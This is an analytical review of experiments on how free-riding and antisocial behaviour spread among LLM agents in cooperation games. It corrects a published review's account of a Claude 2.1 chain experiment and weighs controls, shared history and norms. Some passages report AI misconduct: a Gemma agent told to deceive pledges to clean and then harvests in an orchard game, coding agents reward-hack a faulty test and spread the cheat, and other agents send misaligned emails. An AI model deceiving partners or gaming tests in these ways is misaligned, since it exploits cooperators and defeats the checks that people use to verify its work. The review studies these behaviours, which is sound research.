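Readers may know the experiment from an inaccurate description in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024), a review of work on LLM agents across several fields. Lu and colleagues describe Claude 2.1 agents "connected through a network" that played the game repeatedly, one of them chosen to be malicious. In their account, the malicious agent's direct neighbours cut their contributions significantly in later rounds, and second-order neighbours cut theirs by less. Lu and colleagues take the smaller cut as a sign that groups of LLM agents can resist antisocial behaviour. They kept this description when the review appeared in *Physics of Life Reviews*.

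The agents played one after another in separate two-player games, not on a network, and each affected player had only one later game in which to change its behaviour. The word "network" probably comes from another part of the paper, in which ten agents formed a network of conversations by choosing whom to talk to over 30 rounds. Lai and colleagues drew some players from that group for the other half of their experiment, but the malicious player was always an outsider.

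The review reports that second-order neighbours running Claude 2.1 cut their contributions by a smaller but real amount, which seems to merge two different results. Among Claude 2.1 agents with no shared past, second-order players cut their contributions by more than first-order players did. Among those that had talked beforehand, Lai and colleagues found no second-order effect. The review's description does fit Claude 3 Opus agents that had talked beforehand.

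The mistake reverses the lesson for agents that don't know one another. A reader of the review would conclude that free-riding fades with distance and that LLM agents resist it without special preparation. The review then contrasts this supposed resistance with a GPT-3.5 experiment in which the other agents gave more after a free-rider joined. For agents with no shared past, the actual contrast is between a large drop in giving and the increase in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

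### What a control group could change

Without games in which a player has two ordinary partners in a row, the reported p-values show only that contributions changed between a player's first and second games, not that the free-rider caused the change. Playing a first game with any partner may change what an agent does in the second. The result message includes the arithmetic, and a model that reads it may contribute less because each dollar it contributes brings back only 65 cents. The model may also answer differently simply because the question is repeated. A game with an ordinary partner could instead raise later contributions, since two players who each give $76 both gain about $23. In that case, the reported drops would understate the free-rider's effect.

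Other experiments don't settle which way contributions would drift. The students in Zurich lowered their contributions by about 3% of their money per round, and a similar drift would explain about $3 of B's $38.50 drop. The Qwen 2.5 models that Teo tested kept their contributions flat or raised them. Neither result is strong evidence about Claude 2.1, but a drift large enough to explain the entire drop would be unusual.

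*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) gives another reason to expect little drift. It separates two influences on whether a player cooperates or defects. Reciprocity is how much more often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is the agent's tendency to repeat its own last move. Persistence was stronger, and one model, Qwen, even had negative reciprocity. If Claude 2.1 was similarly persistent, B would probably have kept giving about $72 after an ordinary game. But Lai and colleagues report only what happened after games with bad partners, and measuring reciprocity also requires results from games with good partners.

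Without a baseline, contagion can look much stronger than it is. *Contagion Networks* (2026) used a different kind of experiment to measure how far the preferences of LLM evaluators spread between agents, and found an average contagion score of 0.202. When coin flips replaced the evaluators' decisions, leaving no preferences to spread, the score was still 0.134. About two thirds of the apparent contagion therefore came from the procedure itself, though the task is too different for that fraction to apply to public goods games.

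The missing control would repeat the 20 replays with an ordinary copy of the model in A's place, which would take only 60 short games per model. It would also show whether the second drop really is larger than the first.

### Did the players know they had a new partner?

Each player reads in the instructions that "the game ends" after the pot has been shared out. A player in its first game therefore has no reason to build a reputation or fear revenge, so the high starting contributions can't be an investment in future cooperation with the same partner.

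The player then has to play another game. Lai and colleagues published the prompt that opens a game and the one that gives its result, and neither makes clear that the next partner is someone new. In the opening prompt, "another LLM player" could mean a stranger or the previous partner. The player that wrote about unequal contributions also referred to "the previous round", as if both games were part of one longer game.

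If B thinks it is still playing A, it is giving less to defend itself against a partner who cheated it. C could likewise mistake its next partner for B. Free-riding would still spread along the chain and harm players who had done nothing wrong, but it would spread because players confused their partners, and clear labels might stop it. If B knows that C is a stranger and still gives less, labels won't help.

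LLM agents seem capable of both reactions. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied agents that traded by email. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if at least one of the last five emails from that trading partner had been misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high, or about 1.4 times when comparing emails from the same agent. This is a reaction to the partner who misbehaved, so it supports only the first step.

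Upstream reciprocity means treating a third party the way one has just been treated. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) mentions an experiment by Leng and Yuan that found it in GPT-4. If agents can tell their partners apart, a second-order effect would need something like upstream reciprocity, or at least a general loss of trust. A simple test would be to run the chain twice, once with a sentence saying that the partner is new and once with one saying that it is the same player as before.

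### How far a chain can stand in for a network

Free-riding spreads easily along the chain because each player's only experience of the game is with one bad partner. On a network, C might share a pot with B and four generous agents. B's $46 shortfall would then lower the average contribution of C's partners by only $9.20. If C responded to that average with Claude 2.1's slope of 1.15, it would cut its own contribution by about $11 instead of $53. If C cut its contribution only after losing money, it might not cut at all, because the four generous partners would leave it with a profit.

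In other ways the chain may understate the effect. Each player meets its bad partner only once. On a fixed network, the malicious agent's neighbours would face it every round, and the students in Zurich responded more than twice as strongly to a lasting fall in others' contributions as to a brief one. B's lower contributions could also affect B again through its neighbours on a network, whereas influence in the chain runs only one way.

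The chain can therefore show whether a second-order effect is possible, which was the open question. Using its dollar amounts in a forecast for a network would require separately measuring how agents combine the behaviour of several neighbours.

### No one has repeated the measurement on newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the chain or a later study that measures what LLM agents contribute at different distances from a defector. The models in the original experiment date from 2023 and early 2024 and are several generations old.

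Newer models may behave quite differently even one step away from a free-rider. Seyedin and colleagues put one defecting Qwen agent in a group with four Claude agents, and the group kept a cooperation rate of 99.5% over 20 rounds. They count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so the Claude agents hardly ever stopped contributing altogether, but they may have contributed less.

Several recent studies have planted unusual players or varied what agents see, but they didn't measure effects by distance. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that, for every model, groups ended up much worse off as the share of selfish agents grew. Ilami and Heydari found that low contributions spread more when agents could see more of one another's past actions, but they planted no free-rider. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, a fifth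 of the players on a network chose at random between cooperating and defecting. These players cooperated half the time, so they weren't free-riders. When each player has four neighbours, about 59% of players will also have at least one random neighbour, so few are clearly two steps away from all the random players.

The closest recent experiment is about cheating on programming tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 coding agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and could be passed only by breaking the rules. In each network, one planted agent cheated every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 were ordinary agents, each of which could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round.

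On one programming problem, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. That 30% was about 57 agents per network, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the agents that cheated had never seen its code. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. This looks like strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread beyond direct neighbours in networks of current models.

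Much of the cheating may not have started with the planted agent, however. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 21 agents per network cheated, although at most six could have seen it. Vaid notes that some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and found separately that seeing honest agents fail the faulty test was enough to make some agents cheat. Every network in the experiment had a planted cheater, and Vaid doesn't report how cheating varied with distance from it. The rise to 30% therefore combines the planted cheater's influence with that of agents that began cheating on their own.

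Copying a cheat also differs from copying a low contribution. A neighbour's code gives an agent both a bad example and a method for passing a test that no honest solution can pass, whereas an agent in a public goods game already knows how to contribute nothing. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second programming problem cheated.

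## Whether earlier conversation protects a group

The large drops in giving occurred among agents that had not interacted before. Lai and colleagues also ran the chain with agents that had first chatted for 30 rounds, and among those running Claude 2.1, the free-rider reduced giving much less. This is the strongest evidence that LLM agents can resist free-riding, but it comes from a single group of ten agents, and the protection for the free-rider's direct neighbours almost disappeared with Claude 3 Opus.

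### Thirty rounds of talk

Lai and colleagues called the chat stage a "cocktail party". Ten copies of Claude 2.1, named L1 to L10, took part without being given roles, goals or topics. In each round, an agent could invite one other agent to chat, then accept as many of the invitations it had received as it liked. Each pair that agreed to meet then talked one-on-one until one of them left. Over the 30 rounds, the agents increasingly returned to the same partners.

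In the published sample conversation, L3 and L5 praise each other's wisdom at length while discussing human dignity and the dangers of over-optimization. Neither mentions money or free-riding. Lai and colleagues describe the conversations in general as relentlessly positive, even sycophantic.

Some of the agents then played the public goods game. L1 and L10, which had talked often, gave $87.80 on average when they played each other. L1 and L6, which had never talked, gave $97. Agents with no shared past gave $72.50.

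To test how free-riding spreads, Lai and colleagues chose two groups of three agents, triads A and B. In triad A, a malicious newcomer played L1, then L1 played L10, then L10 played L9. In triad B, the newcomer played L1, then L1 played L6, then L6 played L8. They ran each sequence 20 times.

The researchers think conversation protects agents by building trust and cooperative norms. Since the model's weights don't change, any such trust has to come from the text of the earlier chats, which the model can still read in its context window when the game starts. One player wrote that L1 had shown "a thoughtful commitment to the greater good" in their conversations and gave $100 to match it, which suggests trust in a particular partner. Another wrote that cooperation and collective benefit should come first when possible, which is closer to a general norm.

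### Claude 2.1 resisted, Claude 3 Opus much less

| Player | Gave at first | Gave next | Drop | Drop with no shared past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, one step away, triad A | $100.00 | $79.75 | $20.25 | $38.50 |
| Claude 2.1, one step away, triad B | $100.00 | $86.75 | $13.25 | $38.50 |
| Claude 2.1, two steps away | not stated | not stated | no effect found | $53.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus, one step away | $66.25 | $41.00 | $25.25 | $26.00 |
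| Claude 3 Opus, two steps away | $75.00 | $64.50 | $10.50 | $27.35 |

For Claude 2.1, the direct neighbour's contribution fell significantly less in both triads than it did without a shared past (p = 0.002 for triad A and p < 0.001 for triad B). The lack of a second-order effect is limited evidence of protection, because the second player had little to react to. In triad A its partner still gave $79.75, so a player that gave $100 would have made a profit of about $17. With no shared past, the player in this position lost about $6. If L10 had reacted as L1 did, cutting 20 cents for each dollar of shortfall, it would have given only about $4 less, which could easily go undetected in twenty replays. The result therefore doesn't show how these agents would treat a fellow member who gave very little.

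Claude 3 Opus provides a better test of the second step, because L1's counterpart gave almost the same amount with a shared past ($41) as without one ($39.75). The second player then cut its giving by $10.50 with a shared past and by $27.35 without one. But nearly half of that gap arises because the player with a shared past started $7.85 lower. Pooling the two starting averages for agents without a shared past, as before, shrinks their drop to $18.80. That leaves a protective effect of about $8, for which Lai and colleagues report no significance test.

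Earlier conversation hardly protected Claude 3 Opus agents playing directly with the free-rider, possibly because they wrote longer messages and only about ten rounds of conversation fitted in the context window. Lai and colleagues deleted the oldest conversations to make room for new ones, so these agents may have started the game with less of their shared history in context. Conversation may also protect agents only from members of their own group. The first player faced an outsider, while the second player was let down by a member of its own group, whom it had some reason to forgive.

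### One agent's history, replayed

L1 met the newcomer in both triads, so both direct results for Claude 2.1 come from the same agent with the same chat history. In the replays, this history reliably made L1 more generous after a bad game, but we don't know whether 30 rounds of talk usually have this effect, because another party might have produced different friendships and conversations. Testing that would require many separate parties, with perhaps one chain from each.

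Before the newcomer arrived, L1 and L6, who had never talked, gave more on average in their games than L1 and its frequent partner L10. After meeting the newcomer, L1 gave more to L6 than to L10. Lai and colleagues suggest that differences in the agents' personalities may explain the earlier gap. Agents didn't need to have talked with a partner to be generous to it, so personal trust can't fully explain their generosity.

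The starting amounts are puzzling too. An average of exactly $100 means that L1 gave everything in all 20 replays, although the pairs had averaged $87.80 and $97 in the earlier games. The figures are compatible if L1 also gave $100 in those games and its partners gave less. But then L10 would have given only about $75.60, roughly what agents with no shared past give, which would mean the party had not made it more generous. The mismatch is larger for Claude 3 Opus. Two members of the group averaged $86.88 when they played each other, but the player that met the newcomer started at $66.25, almost the same as an agent with no shared past. Lai and colleagues don't explain the difference.

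Starting at the maximum can also hide part of a reaction. If L1 were willing to give $120 but could give only $100, a bad partner could lower the amount L1 was willing to give by $20 without changing what L1 actually gave.

### A norm, or just warm text?

The agents with a shared past had pages of friendly talk about ethics in their context windows, while the others had almost nothing. That text alone might raise contributions. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested something similar without letting agents talk. Four copies of Llama 3.1 70B played five rounds of a public goods game, each after reading a "bedtime story" that supposedly influenced its behavior. Eight stories were about cooperation and two were nonsense. The researchers then repeated the games with one player that never gave anything.

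The scores below are contributions as a share of the maximum. The last column leaves out the free-rider, and the story scores are averages of the individual stories' scores.

| Text in the prompt | No free-rider | One free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Nonsense stories | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Cooperation stories | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Even a nonsense story made agents more generous, so a norm isn't needed to explain the high starting contributions after the cocktail party. Once a free-rider was present, the cooperation stories worked no better than the nonsense story. The most effective cooperation story raised the score from 0.55 to 0.96 among ordinary players, but only from 0.49 to 0.61 with a free-rider.

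This also makes it harder to attribute all of L1's resilience to warm text, since L1 kept most of its generosity after meeting the newcomer. But L1 met the newcomer only once, while the Llama agents faced their free-rider for five rounds, and the models differ. The effect of a friendly prompt can also wear off without any free-rider. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents told that the game was called the "Teamwork Game" gave 75% of their money in the first round and 55% in the fifth. Lai and colleagues measured only the next game, so their results don't show how long the protection would have lasted.

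The conversations may also have given the agents a goal. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that experimenters often supply the stakes themselves, for example by telling agents to maximize their units. Lai and colleagues' prompt sets no goal, so 30 rounds of talk about compassion and dignity may well lead a model to treat generosity as the goal. The same talk might have less effect in the games of Seyedin and colleagues, who tell each agent to maximize its own earnings.

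A good control would give agents equally long and friendly conversations from a different party, then have them play with strangers. If they resisted the free-rider as well as agents who had talked with each other, a shared past would not be the cause of the resistance.

### Agents copy what their group has done

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied newer models with a shared history of actions instead of talk. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points, any of which it could keep. On 13 of 15 OpenAI models, agents without a history kept an average of between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while those with one kept at most 2.8. A shared history can therefore make agents more generous even when they could keep the points for themselves.

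Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. Agents favored their own group after reading a history in which each group had favored itself. The favoritism nearly vanished when everyone in the history had split points evenly, and agents favored the other group when their own group had done so. This pattern held for all 15 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had split points evenly in almost every game, yet it favored one group after reading a history in which others did. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behavior they had observed and had no lasting attachment to their group.

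If this is right, agents pick up both good and bad conduct from a shared past. That past would protect a group only if it contained many examples of generosity, and a long enough run of free-riding could replace them. The cocktail party contained no examples of contributing, so the newcomer's $0 may have been the first contribution L1 saw from another player, which makes L1's resilience more surprising.

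### Betrayal by a member

Lai and colleagues tested only a malicious outsider, but they warn that betrayal by a trusted member could do more harm. Chen's later experiments support this. In one experiment, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. With 12 of the 15 models, the agent then gave far less to members who had not targeted it. It usually kept eight or nine out of ten points instead of giving them to the other group. Targeting by the other group had no consistent effect on favoritism.

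The members who lost out had not attacked the agent themselves, so its reaction could be the first step in spreading selfishness through a group, but Chen didn't measure whether those members then gave less to others. Agents that had only watched a fellow member being targeted also reported a weaker attachment to the group, with a drop about half as large as the victims'. This was a questionnaire answer, however, and may not predict how much they would give.

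A single cheater had a much narrower effect. When a member cheated without harming the agent, the agent stopped giving points to the cheater on 14 of 15 models but treated the rest of the group almost as before. The agents could do this because they knew who had cheated and chose a recipient for each point. An agent contributing to a shared pot can't choose who benefits.

The most effective remedy after a betrayal was for the rest of the group to reprimand the offenders publicly. On GPT-5.6 Terra, agents favored their own group by 2.3 points 15 rounds later if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 if the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. This fits Chen's explanation, because a reprimand shows the victim that the group as a whole doesn't accept what happened.

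A good record does not always make agents less suspicious after a later failure. In an earlier study, *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), Chen had three copies of a model play a survival game with a scripted teammate. Checking a teammate's work cost a coin, so fewer checks indicated more trust. The scripted teammate failed twice, either near the start or after three reliable games. By the end, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 55% of its checks at the teammate when it had failed early and 39% when it had first been reliable. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious when the teammate had first been reliable. Gemini aimed 43% of its checks at the teammate in that case, compared with 21% when it had failed early.

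After one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their extra checks on the teammate responsible, while the Claude models checked the whole team, including members that had never made a mistake. If contributions work the same way, Claude agents would be more likely to contribute less to cooperative partners after one partner free-rides. This is a guess, because the scripted teammate gave wrong answers and did not free-ride.

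### Explicit norms and public promises

A group can also state its norm openly. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents harvest from a shared stock that regrows only if enough is left. Agents could learn from the most successful members, or propose and vote on a rule that everyone then saw. Without either, groups lasted 16 rounds on average before someone starved or the stock ran out. Learning alone raised the average only slightly, to under 18 rounds, probably because agents copied short-term winners. Voting alone raised it to 27, and to 38 when the agents started out selfish. The experiment shows that an explicit norm can help a group last longer, though every setup also allowed punishment. No setup included a lone free-rider, so the experiment didn't test whether such a norm protects a group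 from one.

The model also affects whether handing down norms strengthens or weakens cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, new agents wrote their strategies after reading advice from the most successful members of the previous generation. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell with GPT-4o, according to *In Search of Machine Normativity*.

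Established norms also vary in how many dissenting agents it takes to overturn them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents settled on a common name, and the experimenters then added agents that always used a different one. The share of added agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with one Llama model to 67% with another. But agreeing on a name is a coordination game, and a norm of giving may be easier to break because each agent earns more by breaking it.

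Talk during the game can raise contributions, especially when it is public. In the groups that Seyedin and colleagues studied without a manager, public messages raised the cooperation rate from 59% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its average contribution from 10 tokens to the maximum of 20. Private messages alone raised the cooperation rate to 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with them than with no messages at all, perhaps because agents used them to make side deals.

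Seyedin and colleagues also mixed five different models in each group and let them talk freely. Without a manager, every mix that included the habitual free-rider Qwen cooperated less, by between 9 and 19.5 percentage points. They conclude that a group can contain the effect of one defector but not two. But a single agent that stops giving lowers a five-player group's cooperation rate by 20 points, so the drop doesn't show that the free-riders changed the other agents' behaviour. Each setup had only five trials.

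Past behavior still matters when agents can talk, but a longer record isn't always an advantage. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that some models cooperate less when they see more past rounds. Messages can help agents recover from a bad round. In the two-player games of *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, the computer randomly reversed 10% of moves, so honest players sometimes defected by accident. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them.

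In the same study, talk helped a deceptive free-rider in a larger group. Four agents shared an apple orchard, and in each round an agent could either harvest apples or clean up pollution, which earned it nothing but kept the apples growing. One agent was instructed to deceive, and the other three were instructed not to take advantage of anyone. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested. When the agents could exchange messages, its earnings rose from 3.76 to 7.13 apples per round, while those of each honest agent fell by about a third, from 2.14 to 1.38. The honest agents also cleaned more often than they did without messages, so judging them only by their contributions would suggest that they resisted the free-rider well.

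## When the other agents give more instead of less

A free-rider doesn't always lower what the others give. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, put one in a group with nine GPT-3.5 agents, and the nine raised their contributions. Lu and colleagues contrast this experiment with the drops that Lai and colleagues measured. The experiment is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5 agents also gave more over time without a free-rider. Later experiments show more convincingly that some agents keep giving, and that the free-rider profits when they do.

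### Nine GPT-3.5 agents and one free-rider

The experiment is part of GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games for testing how well language models make decisions. In its public goods game, ten players have 20 tokens each and play for 20 rounds. The multiplier is 2, so a player gets back only 0.2 tokens for each token it contributes. After every round, the prompt lists what each player gave, so a free-rider is easy to spot. The prompt also includes an instruction to maximize one's own tokens, but no instruction to make up for a missing contribution.

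Normally all ten players are copies of one model. To test whether the agents would notice a free-rider and adjust, Huang and colleagues replaced one copy with a player that gave nothing in any round. "Contrary to expectations", they write, the other nine gave more, "compensating for the shortfall caused by the free-rider". They plot the result without a statistical test, and the text doesn't state how large the increase was.

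All nine agents shared a pot with the free-rider, so the test can't show whether free-riding reaches agents two steps away.

### The agents may have given more anyway

In the ordinary games, with ten GPT-3.5 agents and no free-rider, contributions also rose over the rounds. Huang and colleagues don't report whether contributions rose faster or further with the free-rider.

Their other data suggest that such a difference would have been hard to detect. The benchmark's scores convert directly into tokens, and in five ordinary runs the average contribution ranged from 10.9 to 14.9 tokens, with a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. When a free-rider replaces an average agent, the pot loses 12.2 tokens per round. The other nine agents could make up the full loss by each giving 1.4 tokens more, which is less than the standard deviation between runs.

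An upward drift could hide a drop just as easily. If the nine agents had responded like the Zurich students, with a slope of 0.425, they would have settled only about 0.9 tokens below their usual amount, and a modest drift would have turned that into a visible rise. Contributions that rise after a free-rider joins are therefore compatible with compensation, indifference and even mild conditional cooperation.

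The agents probably weren't deliberately covering someone else's share, because they gave almost as much when giving achieved nothing. With a multiplier of 0, which destroys every token in the pot, they still gave 11.6 tokens on average, more than half of what they had, compared with 11.7 at the usual multiplier of 2. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, with averages ranging from 10.0 to 15.2 tokens. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 didn't understand the rules.

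Agents may also have given more simply because they had more tokens. The prompt lets an agent contribute up to its current token total, which may include earnings from earlier rounds. However, the paper also says that each player has 20 tokens to contribute in each round.

### Some models had nothing left to cut

Huang and colleagues ran the free-rider test only on GPT-3.5, which was unusually generous. The table shows how much several models gave in the same game without a free-rider, converted from their scores. The conversion matters because the first version of *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* gave the highest score for contributing everything, while later versions gave it for contributing nothing.

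| Model | Average contribution out of 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 16.5 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 version (used in the free-rider test) | 12.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 6.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nothing in any of its five standard runs or at any of the five multipliers, so free-riding cannot spread further in a group of its copies. But the amounts depend heavily on the game and the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave about 9% of its tokens here but 55% of the maximum in the "bedtime story" experiment, before it had read any story.

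Newer models can be just as selfish. In *CoopEval* (2026), every model tested, large or small, reasoning or not, always defected in the unmodified social dilemmas, mostly citing self-interest. A free-rider would have had no visible effect on them because they were already defecting.

### Current models beside partners who never give

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. It compares how five current models play a collective-risk game with copies of themselves and with partners who never contribute. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach a target of 120 units, everyone keeps whatever they have left. Otherwise, there is a known probability of a disaster in which everyone loses all their remaining units. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player,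 or 2 per round.

In one set of games, a model played with five scripted partners who always gave 0. The group could not reach the target of 120 units, because a single player can give at most 40. After six or seven rounds, the model could work out from the record of contributions in its prompt that the group would miss the target even if every player gave the maximum from then on.

| Model | Gave with copies of itself | Gave beside five free-riders | Part given after the target was out of reach |
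|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 11.1 |

The figures in the first column are averages over games with a low and a high risk of disaster, while the figures for the scripted partners cover five risk levels. This difference matters little because most of the models gave about the same amount at every positive risk level.

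Only Qwen3-235B gave more when playing with free-riders than with copies of itself. It had given 17.8 units by the time the target was out of reach, nearly as much as it normally gave in a whole game, and it wasted another 12.1 after that. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave its usual 2 units per round until the target became impossible and then stopped, so its lower total isn't a sign that it copied its partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna started giving less before that point. Whether an agent gives more or less alongside free-riders therefore depends on the model, even when the game and the prompt are the same.

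In a game with a target, players can have a good reason to give more when others give less. *The art of compensation* (2022), a theoretical study, mixes adaptive players with artificial players whose behaviour is fixed. The less the fixed players cooperate, the more the adaptive ones do, especially when the risk of disaster is high, because somebody has to prevent it. The public goods game in GAMA-Bench has no target, so a player that cares only about its own earnings never has a reason to compensate. Qwen3-235B's increase is real, but it isn't evidence for the GPT-3.5 result.

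The increase in giving may also depend on the prompt's wording. In the prompt for these games, the pot is a "climate account", the group "must" reach the target and the player has no goal of its own. When Huynh and colleagues told Qwen3-235B that only its own cash mattered, its average contribution in games with copies of itself fell from 18.4 to 8.2 units. They didn't test that instruction in the games with scripted free-riders. Facing five free-riders also differs from facing one, because a group has a realistic chance of making up for one.

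### Keeping on giving means being exploited

Because everyone gets the same share of the pot, a free-rider ends each round ahead of a contributor by exactly the amount the contributor gave. This lead shrinks only if the others give less, so the free-rider can exploit a group that resists the spread of free-riding.

The next table shows the calculation for GAMA-Bench's game, assuming agents usually give 12 of their 20 tokens. If all ten agents gave 12, each would end the round with 32 tokens and the group with 320.

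| What the nine others give | Free-rider ends with | Each other agent ends with | Whole group ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 tokens (full compensation) | 44.0 | 30.7 | 320 |
| 12 tokens (no change) | 41.6 | 29.6 | 308 |
| 6 tokens (half) | 30.8 | 24.8 | 254 |
| Nothing | 20.0 | 20.0 | 200 |

Full compensation restores the group's total, but each of the nine is still worse off than without the free-rider. The free-rider earns more than in any other row. If the nine stop giving, the free-rider earns no more than they do, and everyone is poorer. Stopping isn't a sensible punishment here, since each of the nine loses more than they could save.

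Whether a group "resisted" depends on what the researchers measured. Lai et al. and Huang et al. measured what the other agents contributed. Huynh et al. measured contributions, expected earnings and how often groups reached the target.

In one of their mixed groups, a Qwen3-235B agent played with five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents. Only 11 of 30 games reached the target, while groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached it. Qwen tends to give 2 units per round and then nothing in the last one. When a group needed one more round of equal shares to reach the target, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini in 0.1%. The Gemini agents had kept giving, so free-riding had not spread, but one player's missing 2 units could still expose everyone to the disaster. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did better with a Qwen agent because they usually gave slightly more than necessary.

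### One deceptive agent in an orchard

The orchard experiment in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* mainly measured earnings, and it shows how much a free-rider can take from agents that keep working. Four agents each choose between harvesting and cleaning. Waste grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so on average two agents must clean to keep waste from building up. The apple supply starts to shrink once waste passes 15 units and reaches zero when waste reaches 100. The agents that harvest split the available apples equally.

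All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, and each game lasted 30 rounds. The prompt gave every agent one of three characters. A deceptive agent cared more about its own earnings and could consider misleading the others. A benevolent agent cared about the others' earnings as much as its own and didn't wish to deceive them, but would defend its score if they tried to exploit it. A neutral agent tried to earn as much as possible. The deceptive agent was free to clean, so it is not malicious in the strict sense used so far.

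The experiment covered every group in which one agent had a different character from the other three. The figures are in apples per agent per round.

| Lone agent | Three others | Lone agent, no messages | Each other agent, no messages | Lone agent, with messages | Each other agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive | Neutral | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
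| Neutral | Benevolent | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |
| Benevolent | Neutral | 2.03 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| Benevolent | Deceptive | 1.86 | 2.64 | 0.79 | 3.32 |
| Neutral | Deceptive | 0.85 | 2.51 | 0.90 | 3.45 |

With messages, the deceptive agent's reported lead over each of the others was 5.43 apples per round in the benevolent group and 6.67 in the neutral one. The averages in the table give 5.75 for the benevolent group, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either figure is more than three times the lead without messages.

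The other agents' extra cleaning made this possible. Without messages, the three of them each cleaned in 62% to 63% of rounds on average, or about 1.9 cleaners per round. With messages, this rose to 71% to 78% of rounds, or about 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners, which was enough to keep up with the waste even if the deceptive agent never cleaned.

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent sent a message pledging to clean. Benevolent and neutral agents almost never did this. The other agents could have caught the lie, because the prompt listed what each agent had done. But they had no way to exclude the deceptive agent from the harvest, and if they stopped cleaning, they would also hurt one another.

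The same model behaved differently in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can withdraw cooperation from a specific partner. In a simulation based on the earnings from those games, higher-earning agents gradually replaced the rest, and the deceptive ones died out when agents could exchange messages.

Messages led the other agents to clean more in groups with a free-rider, but the experiment doesn't establish that they were compensating for it. Every group in the comparison, with or without messages, contained a deceptive agent, and the paper gives no cleaning rate for groups without one. The results therefore don't show whether the free-rider's presence led the others to clean more than usual.

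The earnings allow a better comparison. When agents could exchange messages, benevolent agents earned 2.39 apples each beside a neutral newcomer and 1.38 beside a deceptive one, or 42% less. Without messages, they earned more beside the deceptive newcomer (2.14) than beside the neutral one (1.72), and the neutral newcomer took slightly more for itself than the deceptive one. An agent whose only goal was to earn as much as possible therefore harmed a group without messages at least as much as one that was allowed to deceive.

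The group's total earnings alone would not show any of this, because they were higher with the free-rider. With messages, the three benevolent agents and the deceptive newcomer earned a total of 11.27 apples per round, compared with 8.67 when the newcomer was neutral. The group with the neutral newcomer cleaned too much and left apples on the trees. In the other group, the deceptive agent picked the apples that would otherwise have been left, and it took 63% of the group's total.

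*OpenSocialJax* (2026) addresses a related problem in a similar clean-or-harvest world, where a team with few cleaners may be suffering from free-riding or may just have divided up the work. It distinguishes the two by checking whether the team keeps doing as much cleaning in total. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 cleaned almost as much in later trials and their earnings didn't fall, which suggests specialization. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which suggests free-riding. The check works well for spotting neglected work, but each agent's own earnings are needed to detect one agent taking most of the apples while the work still gets done.

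### Avoiding exploitation without spreading it

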